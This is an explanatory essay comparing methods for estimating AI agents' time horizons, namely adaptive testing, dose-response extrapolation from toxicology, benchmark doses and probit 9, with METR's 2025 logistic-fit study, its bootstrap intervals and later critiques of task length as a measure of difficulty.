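In the two-parameter logistic model, a person of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply *P* rises with ability. This is METR's equation if θ is log₂ *h*, *b* is log₂ *t* and *a* is β. In an adaptive test, the computer estimates the person's ability, asks the unused question with the most information at that estimate, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), then updates the estimate and repeats. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) reports that a Bayesian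 version of this loop needed 30 to 40% fewer trivia questions than a fixed test to measure what people knew. This version stops when the best remaining question would give too little information, and it can also penalise questions that take a long time to answer. An evaluator of agents would need both the stopping rule and the time penalty.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to language models. They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of questions in six benchmarks, then tested six other models at many points during training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the adaptive method gave steadier scores than random sampling did with fifty times as many questions. Its scores were also more valid, meaning that they better predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability.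 Compared with an earlier method that used ten questions per benchmark, the adaptive method roughly halved the average error in rank, from 20.0 places to 10.1. Compared with a different method with 143 questions, its error was almost the same (8.6 places against 8.7), but its scores fluctuated much less during training.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same selection rule for safety benchmarks, and *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test for medical questions. The selection rule favours questions with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high only by chance, so the test may appear more precise than it is.

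Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to choose from. Ndzomga tried a simpler method that gives every agent the same tasks, keeping only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. Across eight benchmarks this removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, though one benchmark had only four tasks in that range and was unsuitable. The remaining tasks ranked agents well. Even for agents running on unfamiliar software, the best selection methods put 90% of pairs in the right order. Predictions of the agents' scores were less reliable. At best they explained 90% of the variation when the analysis held out one agent at a time, and 65% when it held out every agent that used the same software.

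A time horizon is an absolute quantity, so ranking agents correctly is not enough to estimate it. Filtering tasks by pass rate would also distort the success curve. If an evaluator kept only tasks that about half of the earlier agents had passed, a typical agent would succeed about half the time on both four-minute and four-hour tasks. The fitted slope would be close to zero, and the estimated horizon could be almost any length. The evaluator has to choose tasks by length alone or use a statistical model that accounts for how they were chosen.

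No published work appears to have used adaptive testing to estimate a time horizon. METR runs every agent on its whole suite. In the worked example, perfect placement would cut the number of tasks an agent attempts by 43%, and a real adaptive test would save somewhat less because it has to find the median first. But many of the skipped runs would be on short tasks that cost little anyway. Like a staircase procedure, an adaptive test would also run out of tasks near the strongest agents' medians.

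## From the median to the tail: low doses and benchmark doses

A chemical's LD50 is little help to a regulator deciding how much of it people may eat every day. The LD50 describes deaths from single large doses, while the regulator is concerned with small doses over a lifetime and with harms such as cancer. Even for the same harm, two chemicals with the same median can differ greatly in the dose that affects one person in a million, because that dose depends on how quickly the risk falls as the dose drops below the median.

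The National Research Council's *Review of Acute Human-Toxicity Estimates for Selected Chemical-Warfare Agents* (1997) gives an example in which 100 units of exposure to a gas affect half of the people, and the slope is 5 probits for a tenfold change in exposure. At that slope, 47 units affect 5% of people. An analyst who knows the median exactly but overestimates the slope as 7 would put the 5% exposure at 58 units, where the true risk is 12%. If the median is also uncertain by a factor of two, the true risk at the estimated 5% exposure could be anything from nearly 1% to nearly 99%, because the curves for these gases are steep.

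The AI agent in the earlier worked example has a slope of only about 1.2 probits per tenfold change in task length, so errors in its median matter less than in the gas example. If the estimated median is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true failure rate at the estimated 95% horizon is between 2% and 10%. But errors in the slope matter more, because overestimating it by 40% makes the estimated 95% horizon too long by a factor of 2.4, while the same mistake raised the gas exposure by a factor of only 1.2.

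Weil (1972) found that dose-response slopes varied so much, even in single-dose tests, that estimating the LD35 from the nearby LD50 was highly inaccurate. Weil preferred a large safety factor, such as permitting 1/5,000 of the lowest dose that had caused cancer. According to the National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation*, regulators historically either divided a dose with no visible effect in animals by a safety factor or, as with radiation, extended the fitted curve to doses without data.

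### What zero failures prove

Safety tests often end with a group of animals in which nothing happened. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% confidence limit for *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

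*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overstates the limit, giving 15% instead of 13.9% for 20 trials and 3% instead of 2.95% for 100. An agent that passes 100 unrelated tasks of the same length may still fail 3% of such tasks. To show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator would need 299 tasks without a failure.

If an agent passes all six runs on each of 50 tasks but always gets the same result on the same task, the upper limit on its estimated failure rate is about 6%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give.

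### Virtually safe doses

Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, argued that no experiment could prove a chemical absolutely safe, so regulators should first decide what risk was small enough. They suggested a risk of one in 100 million, with 99% confidence, as "virtual safety". The 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6 at that confidence, so showing this directly would take 460 million mice with no tumours. In a group that large, some mice would almost certainly develop unusual conditions by chance, and nobody could rule out the chemical as the cause. Mantel and Schneiderman (1975), in *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking*, explained why such "mega-mouse" experiments would be futile.

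Mantel and Bryan proposed testing a moderate number of animals at a higher dose and extrapolating downwards with a deliberately shallow slope of 1 probit per tenfold change in dose. Ordinary poisons had slopes of 10 to 50 or more, antibiotics about 3, and some virus tests about 2.

If none of 100 mice develops a tumour, the upper 99% limit on the risk is 4.5%, which is 1.695 standard deviations below the mean of a normal curve. A risk of one in 100 million is 5.612 standard deviations below. The difference is 3.917 probits, so with a slope of one probit per tenfold change in dose, the tester must divide the dose by 10 to the power 3.917, or about 8,300. The divisor would be 190,000 with ten mice and 1,000 with 1,000 mice, so a company that wanted a higher permitted dose had a reason to run a larger experiment. For methylcholanthrene, a strong carcinogen, the method gave a "safe" dose of less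 than a ten-billionth of a gram per mouse.

The procedure is cautious only if the true slope, averaged over the whole extrapolation, is at least 1. *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens* refined the treatment of spontaneous tumours and allowed analysts to combine experiments, but kept the same slope. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) showed that if a chemical adds to a process that is already causing cancer, the extra risk is proportional to the dose at low doses under almost any model. In that case, reducing the risk from 4.5% to one in 100 million requires dividing the dose by 4.5 million instead of 8,300, so Mantel and Bryan's "safe" dose would be more than 500 times too high.

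Their slope would not be especially cautious for an AI agent either, since it is close to the slope of 1.2 for the agent in the worked example. Some survival curves assume a constant risk of failure per minute, which would also make an agent's probability of failure roughly proportional to task length on short tasks.

### Curves that agree only where there are data

The choice of curve can matter even more than the choice of slope. *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* (Crump, 1984) fitted four curves to an experiment on intestinal defects in rat fetuses exposed to the dioxin TCDD. Only 7 of the 136 fetuses had defects, none in the untreated group or at the lowest dose. Two of the curves included a threshold below which the chemical had no effect. All four fitted the data well. The table shows the doses, in micrograms per kilogram, that each curve gives for two levels of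 risk.

| Risk and type of estimate | Linear with threshold | Polynomial with threshold | Weibull | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, best estimate | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 10%, lower 95% limit | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| One in a million, best estimate | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.0016 | 0.020 |
| One in a million, lower 95% limit | 0.0078 | 0.0000049 | 0.0000043 | 0.00014 |

The curves' best estimates differ by a factor of only 1.13 at a risk of 10%, but by a factor of about 100 at a risk of one in a million, where the lower limits differ by a factor of 1,800. A confidence limit calculated from one curve does not include this uncertainty, because it assumes that the curve is correct. The National Academies concluded that the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) risk estimates from animal cancer tests could be wrong by five or six orders of magnitude.

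### The ED01 study

In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research tried to replace some of this extrapolation with observation. In its ED01 study, named after the dose that affects 1% of animals, the center fed the carcinogen 2-acetylaminofluorene to about 24,000 female mice. An ordinary cancer test used about 50 animals per dose.

Liver tumours increased nearly in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a threshold. Bladder tumours stayed rare at the lower doses and then increased steeply. The same chemical thus produced differently shaped curves in the same mice, so knowing one would not have helped predict the other. A task force of toxicologists that reviewed the study proposed limiting the length of such experiments, but a shorter experiment would have missed most of the dose-related tumours.

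Even with 24,000 mice, the study could measure risks only down to about 1%, which is about 10,000 times the one-in-a-million risks that regulators cared about. Bailey, Williams and colleagues have since run two large studies, one on another carcinogen found in smoke and one on aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, because data at very low doses are still scarce.

### Benchmark doses

Crump proposed stopping the calculation at a risk that an experiment can measure. At the time, regulators usually started from the "no-observed-effect level", the highest tested dose with no statistically significant effect. Smaller experiments tend to give higher no-observed-effect levels, because they are less likely to detect an effect. In one of Crump's examples, a treated group of 100 rats has 3.3 grams more liver fat per animal than the controls, a difference significant at the 1% level. With 25 rats per group,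 the same difference is not significant even at the 10% level, so the dose could pass as having no effect.

Crump suggested choosing a small increase in risk, between 1% and 10%, and estimating the dose that produces it. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the extra risk. If *P*(*d*) is the probability of harm at dose *d*, then

extra risk = (*P*(*d*) − *P*(0)) / (1 − *P*(0))

Extra risk is the chance that the dose harms an animal that would otherwise have escaped harm. If half of untreated animals develop a tumour anyway, an extra risk of 10% means a rise from 50% to 55%. If an agent fails 2% of tasks however short they are, an extra risk of 10% means a failure rate of 11.8%.

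The analyst then takes the lower confidence limit on that dose. In Crump's version, this is the smallest dose for which some curve of the chosen type gives the selected extra risk and has a log-likelihood within 1.35 of the maximum. The 1.35 is half of 1.645², which makes this a one-sided 95% limit. Crump called this limit the benchmark dose, but regulators now use that name for the central estimate and call the limit the benchmark dose lower bound.

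A larger experiment generally raises the lower bound, so companies have a reason to test thoroughly. The method also works when every tested dose has an effect. In a study of the fungicide hexachlorobenzene, rat fetuses had rib defects at all four doses, starting at 10 mg/kg, so the study did not find a no-effect level. A curve fitted to the same data gave a lower bound of 17.4 mg/kg on the dose that produces an extra risk of 10%.

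The last step is to divide the lower bound by safety factors. A common choice is 100, the product of 10 for differences between individuals and 10 for differences between animals and people. Crump had no doubt that our habit of counting in tens influenced this choice. The factor is arbitrary, but it is stated openly, so anyone can dispute it. In an extrapolation to a risk of one in a million, the choice of curve can change the answer by more than a factor of 100 without anyone noticing.

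### Current practice and its critics

EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) recommends always reporting the dose for an extra risk of 10%, because that is near the smallest effect that most animal cancer tests can detect. The analyst may use a lower or higher risk level as the starting point for a safety limit, but must justify it. The analyst fits several curves, rejects those that fit poorly, and compares the rest by Akaike's information criterion, a score that favours a close fit and few parameters. The lower bound comes from the selected curve. *Dichotomous Endpoints*, the manual for EPA's software, recommends initially restricting several of the curves so that their slope cannot become infinite at zero dose, because an infinite slope would often be biologically unrealistic.

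The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) prefers to average the curves, and its current method is the Bayesian one set out by More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*. The method weights each curve by how well it accounts for the data, then combines the curves into a probability distribution for the benchmark dose. The lower bound is the value that the dose has a 95% chance of exceeding. The ratio of the upper to the lower bound shows how uncertain the estimate is. Safety factors stay the same as for a no-effect level. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* followed this guidance with 16 candidate models, combining each of eight curves with each of two assumptions about the scatter of the measurements.

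In the worked example, the logit and probit lines fitted almost equally well, so averaging them from equal starting weights would give the logit about 51% of the weight and the probit 49%. This is better than picking one line, because each estimate would reflect the disagreement between the two. But the average can't account for curves left out of it, and the weights don't show which curve is right where there are no data.

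A dispute over PFAS, a group of persistent industrial chemicals, shows how much the choice of candidate curves can affect the result. *Benchmark dose calculations for PFAS exposure based on two data sets* followed EFSA's earlier rule, which kept every curve that fitted nearly as well as the best one and took the lowest of their lower bounds. That bound was about 1.5 nanograms per millilitre of blood when the candidates included a piecewise linear curve, and 3 to 4 when they did not. EFSA had calculated 17.5 from a less detailed version of the data.

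Another objection concerns the benchmark response, which is the effect size the analyst chooses. *Selection of the critical effect size alters hazard characterization* notes that no universal framework exists for choosing it. EFSA's *Update of the risk assessment of inorganic arsenic in food* gives 10% extra risk as the default for animal data, but cites assessments of arsenic in humans that used 1% and 0.5%. Human studies are often large enough to measure such small effects, and using 10% could require extrapolating upwards beyond the data. More and colleagues also acknowledge that their new method may change the results of earlier assessments, particularly when the analyst supplies prior information about the curve.

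### Probit 9

Plant quarantine uses the opposite end of the curve. Before admitting fruit from a region with fruit flies, officials want a treatment that kills practically every insect. The unofficial American standard is "probit 9". The median is 5 on Bliss's scale, so probit 9 is four standard deviations above it, where the treatment kills all but about 32 insects per million (99.9968%). For agents, this end of the curve corresponds to tasks so long that the agent almost always fails, and it matters to someone who wants to show that an agent can hardly ever complete a dangerous task.

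By the rule of three, showing that the survival rate is at most 0.000032 requires testing about 3 / 0.000032, or 94,000, insects with no survivors. *Review of Phytosanitary Security Based on a Probit9 Treatment Standard* (Griffin, 2013) gives the number as 93,613, and more if some untreated insects also die. One survivor among 35,000 insects is compatible with a survival rate anywhere from 0.7 to 159 per million.

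Extrapolating from smaller tests to the upper tail is no more reliable than extrapolating to low doses. In *Estimation of treatment efficacy when number of test subjects are unknown*, Preisler and Robertson (1992) simulated quarantine experiments and found that a fitted probit line estimated the 99.9968% dose less accurately than models of the number of survivors.

According to Griffin, no specific scientific data support the probit 9 standard. A US Department of Agriculture circular proposed it for fruit flies in 1939, and it became the usual requirement during the 1960s. It also doesn't account for how many insects are present before treatment. If 1% of 36,000 fruits are infested, with one insect in each, probit 9 leaves an average of 0.012 survivors, while probit 7.77 would leave one. Probit 9 treatments can also damage the produce. Fumigating watermelons to that standard may make them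 inedible, and one research team judged probit 8.4 sufficient. *Accelerated Development of Quarantine Treatments for Insects on Poor Hosts* (Follett and McQuate, 2001) describes a standard based on the chance that a mating pair, or one female able to breed alone, survives in a shipment. An agent's low success rate likewise means little without the number of attempts. At 32 successes per million, 100,000 independent attempts should produce about three successes.

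### The tails of the worked example

Fieller's method gives an interval for any point on the success curve, not only the median. *fieller*, a function for insect trials in the statistical language R, offers the doses that kill 50%, 90% or 99% as common choices. If γ is the log-odds of the chosen success rate, the horizon is the length at which *a* + *bx* = γ. The analyst therefore replaces *a* with *a* − γ in the earlier inequality and leaves everything else alone. For the 80% horizon, γ is 1.386 and the inequality becomes

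1.375μ² + 2.256μ + 0.411 ≤ 0

It holds for μ between −1.431 and −0.209, which is 8 to 45 minutes. For the 99% horizon, γ is 4.595 and the limits are −5.36 and −2.18, or 2 seconds to 3 minutes. The table also shows the horizons from the probit line.

| Success rate | Logit horizon | 95% Fieller interval | Probit horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 43 seconds | 2 seconds to 3 minutes | 1 minute 20 seconds |
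| 95% | 4.3 minutes | 37 seconds to 11 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 8 to 45 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour 50 minutes | 1.0 to 3.5 hours | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 10% | 20 hours | 9 to 110 hours | 20 hours |
| 1% | 280 hours | 63 to 6,800 hours | 140 hours |

The upper limit is about three times the lower limit for the median and about 80 times for the 99% horizon, which is far from the middle of the data. The quantity *g* depends only on the slope, so it is 0.14 in every row.

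Switching to the probit barely changes the horizons between 80% and 10%, but it nearly doubles the 99% horizon and halves the 1% horizon. The probit's Fieller interval for the 99% horizon runs from 9 seconds to 4 minutes. The difference between the models grows at higher success rates. Switching to the probit raises the 99.9% horizon from 3 to 19 seconds, and the length at which the agent fails once in a million tasks from 2 milliseconds to 0.8 seconds. No task is that short, so these last two figures describe the formulas rather than the agent.

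The example gives little direct evidence about high success rates. Its shortest tasks take 3.75 minutes, and the agent passed 19 of 20, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. If faulty tools, for example, made the agent fail 2% of even the shortest tasks, it would have no 99% horizon. Neither line accounts for such failures.

Following Crump, an evaluator could instead choose a 10% failure rate, which the data nearly reach. The 90% horizon is 9.9 minutes on the logit line, with a one-sided lower bound of 3.1 minutes, and 9.6 minutes on the probit line, with a lower bound of 3.5 minutes. To establish a 99% success rate directly at some short length, the evaluator would need 299 unrelated tasks of that length without a failure. At eight hours per task, as assumed earlier, writing and checking them would take about 2,400 hours of skilled work, nearly as much as the whole suite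 of 100 tasks in the example.

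## March 2025: METR's first time horizons for AI agents

In March 2025 METR published time horizons for agents built on AI models ranging from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale for agents of such different ability. An ordinary benchmark does not provide one, because the weakest agents cannot do tasks that challenge the strongest. Their method came from psychological testing, but it uses the same curve as dose-response studies in toxicology.

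### Tasks, people and runs

The suite had 170 tasks. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning. To measure AI models as weak as GPT-2, METR also wrote 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing the right file or completing a word of code. The writers of these short tasks did not look at how AI models performed on them until they had finished writing.

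The human times came from more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Most participants were contractors with about five years of experience, and METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and only successes counted towards a task's length. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable times. In RE-Bench, people worked for a fixed eight hours, so METR set the length of every task at eight hours. It set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR staff timed the shortest tasks with a web app because the usual set-up added several seconds to every measurement.

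Each agent made roughly 1,360 runs, about eight per task. Agents tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two agents' results.

### The fit and its results

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted the two-parameter logistic curve described at the start, with a horizon *h* and a slope β. They chose the values that maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ *w* × [*s* log *P* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *P*)]

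Here *s* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, *P* is the success probability on the curve, and *w* is the task's weight. A task in a family of *n* tasks has a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting every task fully and counting every family once. The earlier formula for repeated runs on one task also applies to tasks in one family. Under that formula, the compromise is exactly right when the correlation between tasks is 1/(√*n* + 1), which is one-third in a family of four and one-fifth in a family of 16.

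Once *h* and β are known, the horizon at any other success rate follows:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(0.693/β)

In this formula, β is the slope per doubling of task length. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the exponent as 1/β because β there is the slope per unit of natural logarithm.

The agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon in the March 2025 results, at 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes. METR's error bars at the time extended by a factor of about two in each direction, from roughly half an hour to two hours. The 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of 0.70, which puts the 20% horizon at 3 hours 52 minutes. The curve has only two parameters, so its two ends can't be fitted separately. As METR later pointed out, an agent that improves on tasks near its 20% horizon can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

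The time horizon also depends on the pass mark. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores directly instead of converting them to pass or fail, the same agent's horizon rose to nearly two hours, because averaging half marks on a task is easier than matching a professional half the time.

Horizons had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, by model release date, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. A revised version that includes OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, gives 207 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than any single horizon, and extrapolated that within five years agents would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

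### The bootstrap compared with Fieller's interval

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new task suite. In each round, METR samples task families at random with replacement until it has as many as in the real suite, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It samples tasks within each chosen family the same way, then does the same for the runs of each chosen task. It then recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

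Fieller's interval starts instead from the variances of the fitted height and slope, which the standard formulas calculate as if every result were independent. The two methods cover different kinds of error:

| Source of error | Fieller's interval | METR's bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the results of runs | Included | Included |
| Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty | Included only if each task counts once | Included |
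| Tasks in a family resemble one another | Left out unless the variances are corrected | Included |
| A new suite would have a different mix of lengths | Left out | Included |
| Human times are inaccurate | Left out | Left out |
| The true curve is not logistic | Left out | Left out |

The second row makes a large difference. In the worked example, Fieller's interval for 100 tasks with one run each was 1.0 to 3.5 hours. If the agent made eight runs on each task with the same overall success rates, and an analyst treated all 800 runs as independent, the interval would shrink to between 1.5 and 2.2 hours. Most of that added precision would be false, because runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. In METR's later data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of runs by one agent on one task either all succeeded or all failed, while independent runs would have produced about 60%.

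When METR (2026) announced its second suite, it described its intervals as showing how likely the same estimate would be with an entirely new set of tasks. This is the right kind of uncertainty for a claim about an agent's general ability. But the intervals are too wide for comparing two agents that attempted the same tasks, because their estimates share much of the same error.

The methods also differ when the curve is nearly flat. Fieller's set becomes unbounded, which shows that the data do not limit the horizon. A bootstrap does not show this, because almost every resample produces a nonzero slope and so a finite horizon.

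The strong agent from the earlier discussion of intervals passed 95 of 100 tasks and had a Fieller interval of 26 hours or more. If an analyst resamples those 100 tasks 10,000 times, about 60 resamples contain no failures, so no finite horizon fits best. In about 60 others, the failures fall on the shorter tasks, so the fitted curve rises with task length and the formula gives an absurdly short horizon. In the rest, the curve falls with task length and the horizon is finite, but some slopes are so shallow that the upper limit is on the order of 100 million hours. A reader might see that this number is meaningless, but an upper limit of 200 hours from a slightly steeper curve would look like a real measurement.

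The bootstrap handles moderately shallow slopes better than the delta method does. It uses only the ranking of the resampled horizons, so its interval can extend further above the estimate than below it, and a few resamples with absurd horizons do not affect the limits. But Gleser and Hwang's theorem still applies to the bootstrap, as it does to any method that always gives finite limits. An evaluator could warn readers of this problem by reporting how many resamples had no failures or a slope in the wrong direction. The original fit also penalised steep slopes, which flattened the curves a little further. METR corrected this mistake in 2026.

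### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

During 2025 the strongest agents' horizons rose to between one and four hours, but only 14 of the 170 tasks were that long. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argued that nobody should base forecasts or research priorities on so few tasks. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent had succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which seems too high for a horizon of 59 minutes. But it had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the essay speculates that Anthropic had avoided training its models for such work.

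The fitted curve gives success rates of about 41% in the middle of the first range and 25% in the middle of the second. If each task was either within the agent's reach or beyond it, an agent with a 25% success rate would fail six tasks in a row 18% of the time. The results therefore don't show that the logistic curve was wrong. But six failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%, so they provide little information about the true curve.

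The essay also raised the concern that a company could use HCAST's published task descriptions to train on similar problems, and that one or two extra successes would then lengthen the horizon significantly. In the worked example, changing one failed four-hour task to a success lengthens the horizon by about 9%, or ten minutes, which is small compared with the interval but enough to change the order of two closely matched agents. Thomas Kwa, one of the study's lead authors, agreed that the number and selection of tasks were among the study's main weaknesses. METR said in January 2026 that the suite had originally been large enough but now lacked tasks longer than two hours.

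The essay also recovered the exponential trend from each agent's overall accuracy alone, by assuming a slope of 0.7 for every agent. This works because, when the slope is fixed, the likelihood equations require only that the expected number of successes match the observed number, so it doesn't matter which tasks the agent passed. The Spearman-Kärber method has the same property when the tasks are evenly spaced on the log scale. In the worked example, the agent passed 58% of its tasks, and the point 58% of the way along the log scale from 1.9 minutes to 32 hours is 1 hour 44 minutes, exactly the Spearman-Kärber estimate. METR itself used this shortcut in July 2025 for benchmarks that publish only overall scores. On METR's own task suite, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method and usually within 25%.

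Accuracy and horizon therefore give much the same information on different scales. If tasks are spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 16 hours, the range covers about 16 doublings, and five extra percentage points of accuracy lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.7. A steady rise in accuracy then produces exponential growth in the horizon measured in hours. A METR employee who replied to the essay gave a similar explanation, saying that the task lengths were spaced roughly logarithmically and scores were rising at a roughly constant rate. Whether the growth is "really" exponential depends on whether a doubling of task length is a sensible unit of difficulty.

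The choice of the logistic curve matters less. When the METR employee replaced it with a straight line in the logarithm of task length, the trend was still exponential, but the error bars became huge because some of the fits were very bad. Another reader had already tried a method that assumes no overall shape. For each of many task lengths, the reader estimated the agent's success rate by fitting a straight line only to tasks of similar length. The confidence set contained every length at which a test could not reject a success rate of 50%. Fieller's method works the same way, except that it fits one line to the whole range. The local fits gave a similar trend but somewhat wider intervals, because they ignore distant tasks, which a logistic curve uses to help locate the median.

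The trend is robust mainly because it covers a large range. Horizons doubled nearly 11 times in six years, starting from two seconds for GPT-2. If the horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were wrong by a factor of two, a line drawn between the two models would give a doubling time of 6.1 or 7.4 months instead of 6.7. The same error would matter far more to someone who wants to know what one agent can do.

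### People scored by the same method

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the people who had supplied the human times. It was about 1.5 hours, although it should have been about eight because METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. At face value, the best agent's horizon in March 2025 was less than one doubling behind that of skilled professionals.

METR considers the human figure artificially low. Contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task, and some lacked the expertise their task required. Agents have no such incentive. The comparison therefore does not show that agents were close to matching people who had a reason to persist.

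At the human horizon, only about half of the human attempts succeeded, and METR based the task's length on those successes alone. In its July study, METR instead divided the human time by the human success rate where it had the data. If successful people take 1.5 hours on a task and half of those who try it fail, the task would then count as three hours. Both conventions are defensible, but anyone comparing horizons from different studies needs to know which one each study used.

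### Whether task length is a sound dose

Errors in task length change the ratios between horizons unless they affect short and long tasks equally. Kwa and colleagues encountered uneven errors when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Its task lengths are engineers' guesses of how long each fix would take someone already familiar with the code. Four tasks labeled as under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while the guesses for longer tasks were closer. As a result, the agent built on Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench and 6.4 minutes on METR's suite, while the agent built on OpenAI's o1 had similar horizons on both. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite.

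Human time can also include work that doesn't make a task harder for an agent. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may partly explain why tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for agents. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on "messier" ones, such as those where conditions change or mistakes are hard to undo.

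METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, applied the method to nine other benchmarks. Agents had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were far shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

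The method failed on some benchmarks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suggested that questions about long videos do not require more steps than questions about short ones. Long programming tasks usually do require more steps than short ones, and each step is another chance to fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) developed this idea into a survival curve. METR excluded any benchmark on which more than half of the AI models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling.

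The table shows why a minimum slope is necessary. It describes three imaginary agents that all succeed on 60% of three-hour tasks. The last column gives the factor by which an evaluator would overestimate the 50% horizon after measuring 63% instead of 60%.

| Slope per doubling | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Effect of a three-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 58 minutes | 4.8 hours | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 12 minutes | 9 hours | 1.4 |
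| 0.08 | 2 seconds | 100 hours | 3.0 |

The lack of a link between price and success on SWE-Lancer is more troubling because its freelance jobs resemble METR's own tasks. Kwa still could not explain it in January 2026. However, price is only a proxy for working time, so the result is evidence against using price as the dose, but it does not show that human working time would also fail to predict success. METR recommended reporting the share of the money that an AI system earns instead.

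Stronger evidence against task length comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI models' answers to text-based tasks from across the US economy. Workers with experience of each job estimated how long the task takes and judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits. The log-odds of acceptance fell by only 0.27 for a tenfold increase in task length, which is the slope of 0.08 in the last row of the table. In about half of the job families, the slope could not be distinguished from zero.

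Errors in the workers' time estimates may account for part of this flatness, since they would make a fitted slope shallower. The AI models also produced written answers rather than carrying out long tasks as agents, and no program checked the results. But the slopes were just as shallow or shallower when Mertens and colleagues allowed for differences between occupations, so a mixture of easy and hard jobs does not explain them. Task length seems to be a reasonable dose for self-contained software work but a poor one for much of the rest of the economy.

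A shallow slope also distorts measures of progress. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length at which AI models achieve a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with every seven months in METR's study. Yet success on 90-minute tasks rose only from 60% to 70% in five quarters. With a slope of 0.08, a tiny improvement at every length doubles the horizon. Measured in log-odds of success at a fixed task length, the AI models in that study gained about 0.36 per year. A slope of 0.6 and a seven-month doubling time imply that METR's agents gained about 1.0 per year, nearly three times as much.

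## 2025 to 2026: reading the success curve as a survival curve

METR's logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer but does not explain why. In May 2025 Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose a task is a long series of small steps, each with the same risk of failure, and the agent must get every step right. Doubling the task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

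In survival analysis, the hazard rate is the risk of failing in the next moment for someone or something that has not failed yet. Ord's hypothesis is that an agent's hazard rate is constant per minute of human working time (the agent's own running time plays no part). The success curve is then the curve of radioactive decay:

probability of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. For the agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its horizon of 59 minutes, the hazard rate is about 1.2% per minute. The curve has no separate slope, so the median fixes every other horizon:

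*p*-horizon = *h* × log *p* / log 0.5

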